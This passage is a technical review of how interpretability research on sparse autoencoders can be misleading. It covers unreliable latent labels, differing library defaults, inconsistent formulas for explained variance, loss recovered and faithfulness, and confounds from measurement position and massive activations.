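To see how common this was, pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were top examples and which were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of the top-example sets for neurons, 82 percent of those for randomly chosen directions, and 14 percent of the random sets. A clear pattern in the top examples was therefore no evidence that a neuron was special. Across four text collections, neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns each.

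Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by geometry. Each collection occupies its own region of the model's space, and sentences close together in that space tend to be alike. The sentences furthest along almost any direction therefore often have something in common, but what they share depends on the collection. Annotators also sometimes saw patterns that weren't there. Some directions did keep a stable meaning. Within a single collection, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for 23 to 30 percent of the neuron-word pairs the researchers checked, and for 1.9 percent it did so in all four collections. They advise testing an interpretation on several datasets.

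SAE latents may be less prone to this illusion because they are zero on most text. Twenty examples would cover about a fifth of the places where latent 20156 fired, but less than 1 percent of the roughly 3,500 tokens (0.111 percent of the total) where the GPT-2 latent about versions and changes fired. A mixed corpus helps somewhat. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that a pattern found across several parts of the Pile is more meaningful, but concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron peaks only in one kind of text.

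The examples that activate a latent most strongly also tend to be the clearest. In an experiment in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), raters had to spot the one text that did not activate a latent among several that did. Accuracy was up to 20 percent higher with texts from the top tenth of a latent's activation values than with texts from the bottom tenth. A label can fit every top example and still be too broad. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) points out that raters who see only those examples never learn whether other text that fits the label also activates the neuron.

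### Tests of public labels

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of the labels that OpenAI had published for neurons in GPT-2 XL. Error rates were high even among the labels to which GPT-4 assigned the highest confidence. Changing the neurons also had little or no effect on how GPT-2 XL used the concepts in the labels.

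Labels for SAE latents also vary in quality. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained a labelling system on Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope 2, but filtered them first because they considered the labels' reliability too variable. They used a language model to assess whether each latent's top examples shared a coherent pattern, how specific the label was and how consistently the examples supported it. They kept only the labels that scored well enough.

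A better labelling model helps a lot in some cases. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write new texts to match each label, then measured how well those texts activated the latent. For the same latents in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Neuronpedia's default GPT-4o-mini labels scored 21, while labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 40 and labels by GPT-5 scored 39. But in one layer of Gemma 2 27B, GPT-5's labels scored slightly lower than the defaults, 35 against 38.

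They also describe a label that failed completely. Neuronpedia's default label for one latent was about coding syntax and web development, but a sentence about an HTML template, written to match that label, produced an activation of zero. A sentence about the programming language Dart produced 135.5, well above the latent's listed maximum of 80.6. The listed maximum can be exceeded because the stored "top" examples are only the strongest in the text the site used.

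He, Zhao and colleagues also trained their own labelling system. They used Neuronpedia's default labels as correct answers in the first stage of training, then used measured activations to improve the system. Without filtering or correction of this kind, mistakes in public labels could carry over into the tools meant to replace those labels.

### Cheap checks by outsiders

All of these tests relied on public labels, which is a good reason to publish even unreliable ones. When a company describes a latent only in a paper, readers have to trust the examples the company chose. According to Neuronpedia's *Introduction*, they can test their own counterexamples on the site with "no setup and no GPU". Checking whether a "dashboard" latent responds to cars, for example, takes about a minute.

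The stored data also allows larger audits. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, recomputed the scores of 1,001 label tests for 500 GPT-2 latents, and 112 differed from the scores on Neuronpedia. Chen also showed that a simple rule could do well on these tests without reading the label. Neuronpedia had not stored which tokens the tests highlighted, so Chen reconstructed them from the current code and guessed which version the site had used. Storing a few more fields would have made this unnecessary.

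Careful researchers already treat the labels as leads to check. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents use tools, relied on Neuronpedia's descriptions only to cross-check its own labels. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found some wrong labels but counted the ready-made browser as a practical advantage of SAEs. Researchers could also inspect an ordinary classifier's top examples, but they would have to build the tools first. SAEs may therefore seem easier to interpret than other methods partly because their browser already exists.

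### Libraries and their defaults

The numbers on these pages, and in most papers about SAEs, depend on shared code. Besides TransformerLens and SAELens, researchers use nnsight, which also reads and edits activations, and dictionary_learning. The latter trains and evaluates SAEs on activations it gets through nnsight. SAELens and dictionary_learning store weights in different formats, so an SAE trained with one must be converted before the other can load it. A converter that dropped a scale factor would produce an SAE that loads normally but reconstructs activations badly.

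Checks that seem independent may share code. Decode Research develops both the SAELens library and the Neuronpedia site, which uses SAELens heavily (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026, *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*). If SAELens loads a dictionary incorrectly, someone using it to check a Neuronpedia page could reproduce the mistake.

In January 2026 the site was using nnsight to run several of its models. By August it had moved to its own engine, which gives 34 hook points the same names in every model. In *Introducing: interp-engine*, Lin (2026) reports comparing the new engine's output with that of other engines on more than 50 models and finding several errors in the others. The announcement doesn't name those engines, so their users can't tell from it whether their own results were affected.

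Version 6 of SAELens changed how the library trains SAEs, including how JumpReLU SAEs learn their thresholds. A tiny shift in a threshold usually changes nothing, so ordinary training gives no signal about which way to move it. The usual solution is to let values in a small range centered on the threshold move it up or down. The width of that range is called the bandwidth.

SAELens' migration guide shows that the default JumpReLU bandwidth rose from 0.001 to 0.05 and the default starting threshold from 0.001 to 0.01. The developers wanted thresholds to respond more during training. At the start of training, only values between 0.0005 and 0.0015 could move the old threshold, whereas any positive value up to 0.035 can move the new one. Two papers that both use "a JumpReLU baseline with default settings" could therefore have trained quite different SAEs. If the old thresholds hardly moved, the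 earlier paper's baseline was weaker, which alone would make its new method look better.

The guide also lists options that version 6 removed. The library now always multiplies each latent's sparsity penalty by the length of its direction. A latent with a value of 3 and a direction of length 2 adds 6 to the penalty, rather than the 3 it would add without this scaling. Reusing the penalty's weight from an old configuration may therefore produce a sparser SAE. For BatchTopK SAEs, Decode Research's training documentation gives a default k of 100, so users who don't set k get an L0 of about 100.

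Different evaluation defaults can give the same SAE different scores. The last of three SAELens versions released on 10 October 2025 made the default behaviour of the evaluation function, run_evals(), match that of the command-line tool (*Releases*, 2025). Before then, two people could have scored the same SAE with the same version of the library and got different results because one used a Python script and the other used the command line. Which settings differed isn't specified in the release note.

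The start-of-text token shows how large such a difference could be. Suppose an SAE explains 80 percent of the variance on ordinary tokens but 99 percent on the start-of-text token, whose activation vector is 30 times as long. In 128-token sequences, the explained variance is 80 percent without that token and about 97 percent with it.

An earlier fix that day concerned the same token. The code in SAELens' example notebooks looked in the wrong part of the configuration for the setting that adds a start-of-text token. Depending on how the code handles a missing setting, a notebook could crash or, worse, run with the wrong value without anyone noticing. Models tend to produce an extremely large activation at the first position, whatever token is there. As Chen explains, if an SAE was trained on text with a start-of-text token and someone later omits it, the SAE treats the first real word as that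 outlier. First words could then fill a latent's list of top examples. When Chen ran GPT-2 small locally, the activations matched Neuronpedia's public ones only with the start-of-text token included.

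## How metrics with the same name differ

Two groups can run the same dictionary on the same tokens and report different scores, because researchers use one name for several formulas. Some of the formulas differ only in scale, but others change which dictionary scores best.

### Explained variance

Explained variance is one minus the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), and researchers calculate FVU in at least three ways. With activations xₙ for N tokens, reconstructions x̂ₙ and an average activation μ, two of them are:

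    FVU_A = Σ ‖xₙ − x̂ₙ‖² / Σ ‖xₙ − μ‖²
    FVU_B = (1/N) · Σ ( ‖xₙ − x̂ₙ‖² / ‖xₙ − μ‖² )

FVU_A divides the total squared error over all tokens by the total squared distance of their activations from the average activation. FVU_B computes this ratio for each token and then averages the ratios. A token close to the average activation has a small denominator, so FVU_B gives its error much more weight.

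Suppose four activations are single numbers, −10, −1, 1 and 10, and an SAE reconstructs them with squared errors of 10, 0.5, 0.5 and 10. FVU_A is 21/202, or about 0.10. FVU_B is the mean of the four ratios 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, which is 0.30. The SAE therefore explains about 90 percent of the variance under FVU_A and 70 percent under FVU_B.

The two metrics can also rank SAEs differently. A second SAE with squared errors of 20, 0.1, 0.1 and 20 has an FVU_A of 0.20, twice as bad as the first SAE's, but an FVU_B of 0.15, half the first SAE's.

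The third version calculates FVU for each dimension of the activation and averages the results, so a dimension that hardly varies counts as much as one that varies a lot. Suppose two independent dimensions have variances of 100 and 1, and independent errors with mean squares of 1 and 0.5. FVU_A is 1.5/101, or about 0.015, while the per-dimension average is about 0.26. This version also depends on the choice of axes. Rotating them by 45 degrees would lower the average to about 0.015, although the reconstruction would be no better.

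Crosscoders reconstruct several layers at once, so researchers must also choose how to combine the layers when they calculate FVU. If they join the layers into one long vector, the layers with the largest variance dominate the result. It is safer to calculate FVU for each layer and average the results only if they are similar.

Published descriptions of a metric often fit more than one formula. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) describes explained variance as the fraction of variance that the reconstruction preserves. The model card *sae_qwen3_8b_L24_d65k_k80* reports an explained variance of about 0.804 but gives no formula. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) does give a formula, 1 − FVU_A. Chanin found that explained variance is one of the steadiest metrics in SAEBench, so readers could easily mistake a gap caused by the formula for a real difference.

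### A clustering result that needed correcting

Stefan Heimersheim, who posts as StefanHex, ran into this problem while testing whether SAEs do more than group similar activations. Heimersheim sorted activations from Pythia-70M into 4,096 or 16,384 clusters and replaced each activation with the centre of its cluster. This is roughly what a TopK SAE with a single active latent does. Heimersheim then added the results to a Neuronpedia graph of SAE scores.

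Heimersheim scored the clusters with a version of FVU_A, but the SAE scores on the graph came from SAEBench, which used FVU_B. Clustering initially seemed to explain up to 90 percent of the variance, and only SAEs with an L0 above 100 matched it. Josh Engels tried to reproduce the result and got only 60 percent, or 72 percent with Heimersheim's formula.

Heimersheim's code also mistakenly measured variance from zero instead of from the average activation, which makes the denominator too large and the score too high. With 4,096 clusters, fixing this lowered explained variance from 88.9 to 85.7 percent at layer 3 and from 80.4 to 72.0 percent at layer 4. The effect could be far larger in other data. If the four activations in the earlier example were each 100 higher, with the same errors, the faulty formula would give 99.95 percent instead of 90.

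Heimersheim considered the missing average a minor error and the mismatched definitions a major one. After both corrections, clustering explained 72 to 87 percent of the variance, about as much as basic SAEs and less than the better ones. Heimersheim concluded that the result was evidence neither for nor against SAEs.

Heimersheim then calculated both versions of FVU for a set of SAEs and found them roughly proportional, though the ratio was different at layers 3 and 4. Using either formula consistently should therefore give much the same ranking of SAEs within a layer, except for an SAE that is unusually good or bad at reconstructing activations near the average.

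SAELens and SAEBench both used FVU_B at the time, but even people who read the code could miss this. One reader pointed to a line in SAELens that seemed to sum the errors and the variance separately, as FVU_A does. Heimersheim replied that this line summed over the dimensions of each activation, and that the code divided before averaging over tokens.

Heimersheim contacted SAEBench's developers about switching to FVU_A or offering both formulas. David Chanin, who co-wrote SAEBench with Karvonen and colleagues, later used FVU_A for the artificial data in SynthSAEBench (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso). Anyone comparing old and new scores from these libraries needs to check which formula each version of the code used.

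### Loss recovered

Loss recovered scales the damage an SAE does to the model's predictions against the damage from ablation:

    loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_SAE) / (L_ablated − L_original)

Suppose the original loss is 2, the SAE raises it to 3, zeroing the activation raises it to 13, and replacing the activation with its average raises it to 8.

| Version | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
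| Compared with zero ablation | (13 − 3) / (13 − 2) | 91% |
| Compared with mean ablation | (8 − 3) / (8 − 2) | 83% |
| Compared with the original loss | 1 − (3 − 2) / 2 | 50% |

The last version comes from *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, which uses no ablation and warns readers not to compare its scores with those SAELens calculates from zero ablation.

Zero ablation especially inflates the scores of SAEs trained on the residual stream. Zeroing an MLP's output removes only one contribution to the stream, whereas zeroing the stream itself removes everything the model has computed for that token so far. The loss then rises enormously, and almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, the training report for Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries, acknowledges that this inflates their scores.

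At a single hook point, with the same model and text, the original and ablated losses are the same for every SAE, so switching from zero to mean ablation changes every score but can't change how the SAEs rank. Comparisons between hook points are riskier. Suppose zeroing an attention output raises the loss from 2 to only 2.5, and an SAE there raises it to 2.1. That SAE recovers 80 percent, less than the 91 percent in the table, although it raises the loss by only a tenth as much.

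Researchers have kept using zero ablation partly out of habit. The developers of Gated SAEs, which calculate separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, used it in their 2024 paper. When a reader asked why, they replied that it wasn't a great baseline but they had kept it mostly for continuity with Anthropic's earlier work. It was also easier to explain, because with mean ablation they would have had to specify which text the average came from. They argued that the choice didn't matter for their purpose of comparing Gated SAEs with ordinary ones. An updated version of the paper included the raw losses so that others could rescale them. Publishing raw losses is probably the best solution, since readers can use them to calculate any of these scores.

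### Loss measured in training compute

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, argues that even raw losses are misleading. Cutting a language model's loss from 5.0 to 4.5 takes far less training compute than cutting it from 2.0 to 1.5. An SAE that raises the loss from 1.5 to 2.0 therefore destroys much more of what the model learned than one that raises it from 4.5 to 5.0. Bushnaq proposes instead estimating the compute needed to train a model to the same loss as the original model with the SAE inserted.

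A made-up example shows how much the choice of metric can matter. Suppose that loss approaches a floor of 1.7 as compute increases, and that the distance to the floor shrinks in proportion to compute^−0.15. An SAE that raises the loss from 2.0 to 2.1 increases that distance from 0.3 to 0.4. A model trained with about a seventh of the compute would also have a loss of 2.1. But if zero ablation gives a loss of 13, the same SAE recovers 99 percent of the difference between the zero-ablation loss and the original loss.

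Bushnaq estimated that the best SAEs then available typically reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of its compute. The best result Bushnaq knew of was about a tenth, for the GPT-4 dictionary with 16 million latents in OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. The figures are rough, partly because most papers didn't give enough information for the conversion. They apply to one SAE at one layer, and tracing a computation through several layers would require several SAEs at once.

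The main objection is that the conversion requires losses for smaller models trained in a comparable way, and fitting an accurate curve to those losses is hard. One of the Gated SAE developers considered the measure a useful but resource-intensive addition to loss recovered, not a replacement. The measure mainly changes how good the best SAE looks. It would not change the ranking of SAEs at one hook point in one model, because a higher loss always corresponds to less compute.

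### Automated interpretability scores

The common automated interpretability scores all test a label, but they set the language model different tasks:

- In simulation, the model reads the label and predicts the latent's value on every token. The score is usually the correlation between predicted and real values.
- In detection, the model gets several texts and decides which of them activate the latent.
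- In fuzzing, the texts contain highlighted tokens, and the model decides whether the highlights match the tokens where the latent fires.

Detection and fuzzing take less compute than simulation because they need only a yes or no for each text. The scales also differ, so random guessing gives a correlation of about 0 in simulation but an accuracy of 0.5 in a detection test with equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts. The *sae_qwen3_8b_L24_d65k_k80* card reports 0.724 for detection and 0.786 for fuzzing. Comparing this SAE's fuzzing score with another SAE's detection score could suggest an advantage that doesn't exist.

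The tasks can also rank labels differently. For a latent that fires on full stops in legal documents, the label "legal documents" would do well in detection but would be little help in fuzzing, because it doesn't indicate which tokens matter. The label "full stops" would have the reverse result, because it identifies the tokens but applies to nearly every text.

Results also vary within a single task. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues) tested simulation, detection, fuzzing and a fourth score on two models, varying four aspects of the scoring process. It found that these choices accounted for most of the variation in scores. Comparisons between papers usually assume instead that a score mainly reflects the latents.

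A poor score for a latent's label can mean that the latent has no clear meaning or that the labelling model failed to find it. The odd-one-out test from *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* avoids this ambiguity because raters see no label and can succeed only if the texts that activate the latent have something in common. The test suits researchers comparing dictionaries, but detection or fuzzing is more useful for checking whether the labels on a website are reliable.

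### Feature absorption

An SAE may have a latent that fires on most words starting with L but not on "lion", because a more specific latent for lions encodes the first letter instead. This is called feature absorption. It makes latents misleading, since someone who used the starts-with-L latent as a detector would miss "lion" without knowing it.

Researchers use two metrics to find it. The original one, based on ablation, estimates how much each latent contributes to the model's answer when someone asks for the word's first letter. It counts a word as absorbed if one other latent does the work of the expected latent. The newer one, which SAEBench uses, is based on projection. It takes the direction in the activation that represents "starts with L" and calculates how much each latent adds along that direction:

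    contribution of latent i = zᵢ · (p · dᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the latent's value, dᵢ is its direction, and p is the concept's direction. Suppose the lion latent contributes 3.5, the starts-with-L latent contributes nothing, and all other contributions are small. The projection metric counts this as absorption whether or not the model uses the lion latent to answer the question.

Most research on absorption has used first letters. In *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, Jakub Dvořák tried both metrics on a different property, whether a word is capitalised, using Gemma Scope dictionaries. The projection metric found absorption in 12 percent of 130 cases, compared with 3 percent for a random direction. The ablation metric found none in 727 words for Gemma 2 2B or in 273 for the 9B model.

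Dvořák checked some simple explanations for the zeros. The 9B model did the task with 91 percent accuracy, and the ablation metric did find absorption of first letters at the same layer. Dvořák suspects that the SAE spreads capitalisation over several latents. If so, one of them may have the largest projection even though the model doesn't rely on it as a substitute.

The evidence is still limited. The 12 percent is only slightly above what chance could produce, and the experiment covers one property, one family of models and one type of SAE. Dvořák also didn't test whether the two metrics rank dictionaries differently. One weakness of the ablation metric is that it depends on how well the model does the task. As accuracy on first letters rose from 53 to 97 percent, the absorption rate measured by ablation rose from 1.1 to 3.0 percent, while the rate measured by projection stayed at around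 60 percent.

SAEBench reports two absorption scores. An April 2025 result file for a Matryoshka SAE, *gemma-2-2b-res-snap-matryoshka-dc*, gives a full absorption score of 0.037 and an absorption fraction of 0.052. The full score is the share of words on which another latent takes over completely, while the fraction also includes partial absorption. The two scores can rank letters differently. In this file, V has a lower fraction than L (0 against 0.009) but a higher full score (0.005 against 0.004). The file lists the prompt, the thresholds and the SAELens version, but gives the exact version of SAEBench's code as "Unknown".

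### Dead latents

A dead latent never fires, so it takes up space in a dictionary without contributing anything. Researchers can't test a latent on all possible text, so they have to decide how long it must go without firing before they count it as dead. For Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries, the limit during training was 5,000 steps.

If each step covers 4,096 tokens, 5,000 steps cover about 20 million. A latent that fires on average once per 10 million tokens has a 13 percent chance of not firing at all in those steps. In a test on 3.1 million tokens, the amount Neuronpedia uses for many of its pages, the chance of it not firing is 73 percent.

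The number of test tokens can change which SAE appears to have more dead latents. Suppose that 5 percent of SAE A's latents never fire. In SAE B, 1 percent never fire and another 10 percent fire once per 10 million tokens on average. On 3.1 million tokens, about 8 percent of B's latents appear dead, compared with 5 percent of A's. On 100 million tokens, nearly all of B's rare latents fire at least once, so its share falls to about 1 percent while A's stays at 5. A short test therefore gives dictionaries a worse score for having very specific latents, which may be what a researcher wants from a large dictionary.

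### Circuit faithfulness

A circuit is a small part of a model that supposedly produces a particular behaviour. Researchers test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour survives. They call the result the circuit's faithfulness. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that go into this test:

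- how finely to divide the model, for example into layers, attention heads or neurons
- whether to ablate a component's whole output, a single connection between two components, or a whole path from input to output
- what to put in place of the real activation, such as zeros, noise, an average, or the activation from another prompt
- whether to ablate at every token or only at some
- whether to remove information from a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one
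- whether to ablate the circuit or everything else

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

Their main example is a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small for sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The model should continue with "Mary". The researchers who discovered the circuit measured how much more strongly the model favoured the right name over the wrong one:

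    faithfulness = 100 × (right − wrong, circuit only) / (right − wrong, full model)

"Interpretability in the Wild" reported that its circuit achieved 87 percent of the full model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. The test ablated components outside the circuit by replacing their outputs with averages from similar sentences about three different people. Miller and colleagues found that scores rose substantially when they ablated connections instead of whole outputs. Scores fell when they used activations from individual sentences instead of averages, and when they ablated at every token. The original paper described the circuit as a set of connections at particular tokens, so ablating connections at particular tokens is the closest test of its hypothesis. With that method, the median score was well over 100 percent, which means the circuit typically favoured the right name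 more strongly than the full model did.

The order of averaging matters here, as it does for explained variance. The original researchers averaged over all prompts before dividing. Miller and colleagues got much higher scores when they divided for each prompt and then averaged. Suppose the full model favours the right name by 4 points on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit favours it by 3 and 1. The first method gives 4/4.5, or 89 percent. The second averages 75 and 200 percent to get 138 percent. When the full model barely favours either name, the denominator is close to zero, so some prompts scored tens of thousands of percent.

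Another common version of faithfulness subtracts the fully ablated model's score from both the numerator and the denominator, much as loss recovered does. If the full model scores 4, the circuit 3 and the fully ablated model 1, faithfulness is 75 percent without the subtraction and 67 percent with it.

Ablation choices can also determine which circuit counts as correct. Miller and colleagues showed this with tiny transformers compiled from short programs, so the algorithm was known. One of these models calculates what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries two kinds of information, but the model uses only the position of each token. Zeroing the connection destroys the position, so the circuit must include the connection. Replacing its activation with one from another input leaves the position unchanged, so the circuit can leave it out.

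An earlier comparison of three automatic methods for finding circuits had not accounted for this. Its answer key contained the connections needed under zero ablation, but the methods used activations from other inputs, or approximated doing so. None of them fully matched the key, and the comparison penalised them for results that were correct for the ablation they used. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on connections and changed the key to fit the ablation. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly.

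### Bugs, alternatives and improvements

Heimersheim's missing average was a bug, meaning that the calculation did something its developer didn't intend, and the right response was to correct the published numbers. FVU_B is harder to classify. One participant in the discussion thought it had to be a bug, because the result isn't a fraction of the variance and its denominators can be close to zero. Heimersheim also found FVU_A more sensible, but had the impression that people saw the two as alternative definitions.

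Legitimate alternative metrics suit different questions. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for researchers who want their circuit to include the mechanism that recognises that a name should come next. Mean ablation is better for those who take that mechanism for granted and want to know how the model picks the right name. Detection and fuzzing also suit different questions. Papers can report both results, as long as each has its own name.

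Before calling a new version of a metric an improvement, researchers need evidence that it tracks what they care about better than the old one. A good argument for scores without labels is that they remove a known source of confusion. The projection metric for absorption doesn't yet have comparable support outside spelling tasks, because its results there differ from the ablation metric's and nobody knows the right answer.

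Even when a metric's new version is a real improvement, its scores can't be compared directly with older results. Researchers in machine translation and image generation have had this problem with their standard metrics, BLEU and FID. If someone scores a new SAE with the new version but copies the baseline's score from an older paper, the difference between the two scores partly reflects the change in formula, so the baseline needs rescoring too.

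## Experiments on mismatched setups

Two scores from the same formula aren't comparable if researchers applied it at different tokens or to dictionaries trained differently. Several recent experiments show how much one part of a setup matters by changing it while holding most of the rest fixed.

### Where researchers measure a latent's effect

To test whether a model relies on a latent, researchers often switch it off and see how much the model's predictions change. A latent usually fires at many tokens, and researchers conventionally measure at the one where its value is highest. Noël (2026) points out in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* that the dictionary determines which token this is. Two dictionaries can contain nearly the same latent but have its highest value at different tokens, so researchers who compare them measure at different tokens.

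The test has two steps:

    h′ = h − a·d
    effect = Σ p(t) · log( p(t) / p′(t) )

The first line subtracts the latent's value a times its direction d from the activation h. In the earlier two-number example, this subtracts (2.7, 3.6) from (3, 4) and leaves (0.3, 0.4). The second line is the KL divergence, which compares the model's probability for each possible next token t before the edit, p(t), with its probability afterwards, p′(t).

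The result depends heavily on the token. When the model is choosing between two words, an edit that moves their probabilities from 80 and 20 percent to 50 and 50 has an effect of 0.19, while one that moves them from 99 and 1 percent to 98 and 2 has an effect of 0.003. Editing the same latent could produce either effect, depending on the sentence.

Noël trained six TopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and another six on Gemma 3 1B. The six SAEs for each model started from the same random weights, so each latent began as the same direction in all six. In each set, one SAE had standard settings and the other five each changed one thing: one had a learning rate ten times lower, one had 41 active latents instead of 82, one saw the training text in a different order, and two had their directions held close to their random starting points, each at a different strength.

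In the per-dictionary design, Noël followed the usual practice and tested each SAE at its own top tokens, up to six per latent. In the shared-position design, Noël picked tokens where all six SAEs activated the latent and tested every SAE there.

Two SAEs had the same top token for an average of only 13.9 percent of latents on Gemma 2 2B and 11.3 percent on Gemma 3 1B. Picking at random among the tokens where a latent fires would give 3.5 percent agreement on Gemma 2 2B. Agreement on that model fell from 18.1 percent with 96 sequences to 10.0 percent with 1,536, because more text adds tokens to choose from.

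Noël then split the variation in measured effects into parts, one of which is the interaction between latent and dictionary. Suppose latent A has an effect of 4 in one SAE and 2 in another, and latent B has effects of 2 and 4. Each latent averages 3, and so does each SAE, so all the variation is interaction. Someone reading these numbers would conclude that which latent matters more depends on the dictionary.

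In the per-dictionary design, the interaction accounted for 7.6 percent of the variance on Gemma 2 2B and 11.9 percent on Gemma 3 1B. When the same latents were measured at shared positions, it fell to about zero and 2.4 percent, respectively. Most of the apparent disagreement between dictionaries therefore came from measuring at different tokens.

The fix covers only the latents that fired in all six SAEs at a common token, which were 55 percent of those tested on Gemma 2 2B and 35 percent on Gemma 3 1B. With the other latents included, the interaction in the per-dictionary design was larger (18.4 and 24.8 percent), but it is unknown how much of that would disappear at shared positions. Noël also tried a second rule for choosing the tokens. The result for Gemma 2 2B stayed the same, but the interaction on Gemma 3 1B was 6.3 percent instead of 2.4, so part of the drop there depended on the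 rule.

Even 11.9 percent is a modest share of the variance. In an early run with 96 sequences, differences among a latent's own top tokens accounted for 67.4 percent, so one measurement per latent is unreliable even for someone who studies a single dictionary.

The SAEs in this experiment were each trained on only 12 million tokens, but Noël found the same disagreement among dictionaries that Google trained on billions. Across 15 pairs of Gemma Scope dictionaries, matched latents had the same top token 30 to 48 percent of the time. In the two pairs that Noël examined more closely, even latents with nearly identical directions had the same top token only 52 and 60 percent of the time.

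An earlier version of Noël's paper reported only the per-dictionary design and concluded that causal importance isn't a property of the latent. Noël retracted that conclusion after the shared-position measurements. The old data couldn't have settled the question, since only 49 of 5,436 latent-token combinations were common to all six SAEs.

### Edit size, special tokens and a reporting protocol

Switching off a latent changes the activation more when the latent's value is large, and frequent latents tend to have larger values. The median change had a length of 3.60 for the rarest tenth of latents and 14.76 for the most frequent tenth. Researchers can report the raw effect of switching off a latent or divide it by the length of the change.

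Noël compared rare latents in a trained dictionary with latents of similar frequency in an untrained one. The trained latents typically had 0.68 times the raw effect of the untrained ones, but 1.69 times the effect per unit of edit. Both differences were statistically significant, but the exact ratios are uncertain because the groups had only 40 and 35 latents. Both measures can be useful, since the raw effect measures how much the model's output depends on the latent at its usual strength, and the scaled effect measures how sensitive the output is to that direction.

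Noël says that the handling of special tokens can also reverse a comparison, but gives only a change in one score as evidence. Including the start-of-text token lowered a Gemma Scope dictionary's explained variance from 0.863 to −3.5. A negative value means the reconstruction is worse than always guessing the average activation.

The proposed protocol asks researchers to:

- report the token where they measured each effect, and how many tokens they used per latent
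- divide the effect by the length of the edit
- drop special tokens before averaging, and check that explained variance has a sensible value
- report results for several reasonable training choices instead of a single comparison

The last item matters because Noël's own results varied widely. SAEs that were free to learn their directions had 1.007 to 2.297 times the effect of SAEs whose directions stayed near their random starting points, depending on which two SAEs Noël compared. A few latents can also dominate an average. In nine Gemma Scope dictionaries, the top 5 percent of latents accounted for 36 to 73 percent of the total effect.

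Noël checked five papers that switch off single latents, including two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, and concluded that none fully reported where it measured. This is evidence only about reporting, since the researchers may have taken precautions without describing them. The conclusion also seems too harsh on one of the five, because Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) state in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* that they averaged each effect over every token where the latent was active. Averaging makes the result much less dependent on any one token, although the dictionary still determines where the latent is active.

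### Very large activations

In some models, the extremely large activations at the first token also occur at a few later tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, because these outliers all point in roughly the same direction, 70 to 99.9 percent of the total variance in the middle layers of ten models lay along one line, called the first principal component (PC1).

An SAE can get an excellent score by reconstructing PC1 and doing a mediocre job on everything else. If its error along PC1 is negligible,

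    FVU outside PC1 ≈ total FVU / (1 − PC1's share of the variance)

In Qwen 2.5 7B, PC1 accounted for 99.888 percent of the variance, and the SAEs' total FVU was 0.00037. The SAEs therefore explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but left 33 percent of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

PC1 also distorts rankings of important latents. The study trained several TopK SAEs per model with different random seeds, and ranked latents by how much the model's prediction loss rose when each was set to zero. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important latents had no close match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

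The likely reason is that an SAE can build PC1 from many combinations of latents, and different runs learn different ones. Similarly, a step east can be one step due east, or a shorter step northeast plus one southeast, because the north and south parts cancel. Removing one of the two diagonal steps leaves a large error to the north or south. A latent that acts like one of these steps therefore looks very important when it is removed, even though another run would have built PC1 without it.

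To test the correction, the researchers subtracted PC1 from the activations, trained new SAEs on the rest, and added PC1 back to the reconstructions. Different scores responded very differently:

- In the seven affected models, the share of top-50 latents that recurred in another run rose from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent.
- Error outside PC1 fell by 33.9 percent in Qwen 2.5 7B but by at most 4.9 percent in the other models.
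- Automated interpretability scores for the most important latents rose in GPT-2, three Pythia models and Qwen 2.5 7B. In Pythia-1.4B, one pair of labelling and scoring models gave 0.551 before and 0.732 after, where 0.5 is guessing. Scores fell in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B.
- Sparse probing accuracy, averaged over four tasks, changed by less than one percentage point in every model.

Probing alone would suggest that the correction does nothing, but the top 50 latents alone would suggest that it is essential. A further test supports the second view for people who use such rankings to choose latents. The researchers tried to change a model's choice between "is" and "are" by editing five of the top 50 latents. In Pythia-1.4B, this never worked with the standard ranking, but it worked 31.9 percent of the time when they excluded latents aligned with PC1 from the ranking, without any retraining.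 In Gemma 2 2B, where PC1 is weaker, it worked about 65 percent of the time with either ranking.

Simply skipping the first token is enough in some models but not in others:

| Model | PC1's share, all tokens | PC1's share without first and special tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no start-of-text token added | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 76.5% | 14.9% |
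| Gemma 2 2B, no start-of-text token added | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

When it works, the benefit is large. In a ten-seed version of the GPT-2 experiment, leaving the first token out of the ranking raised the share of recurring top-50 latents from 5.5 to 70 percent, without any change to the dictionaries.

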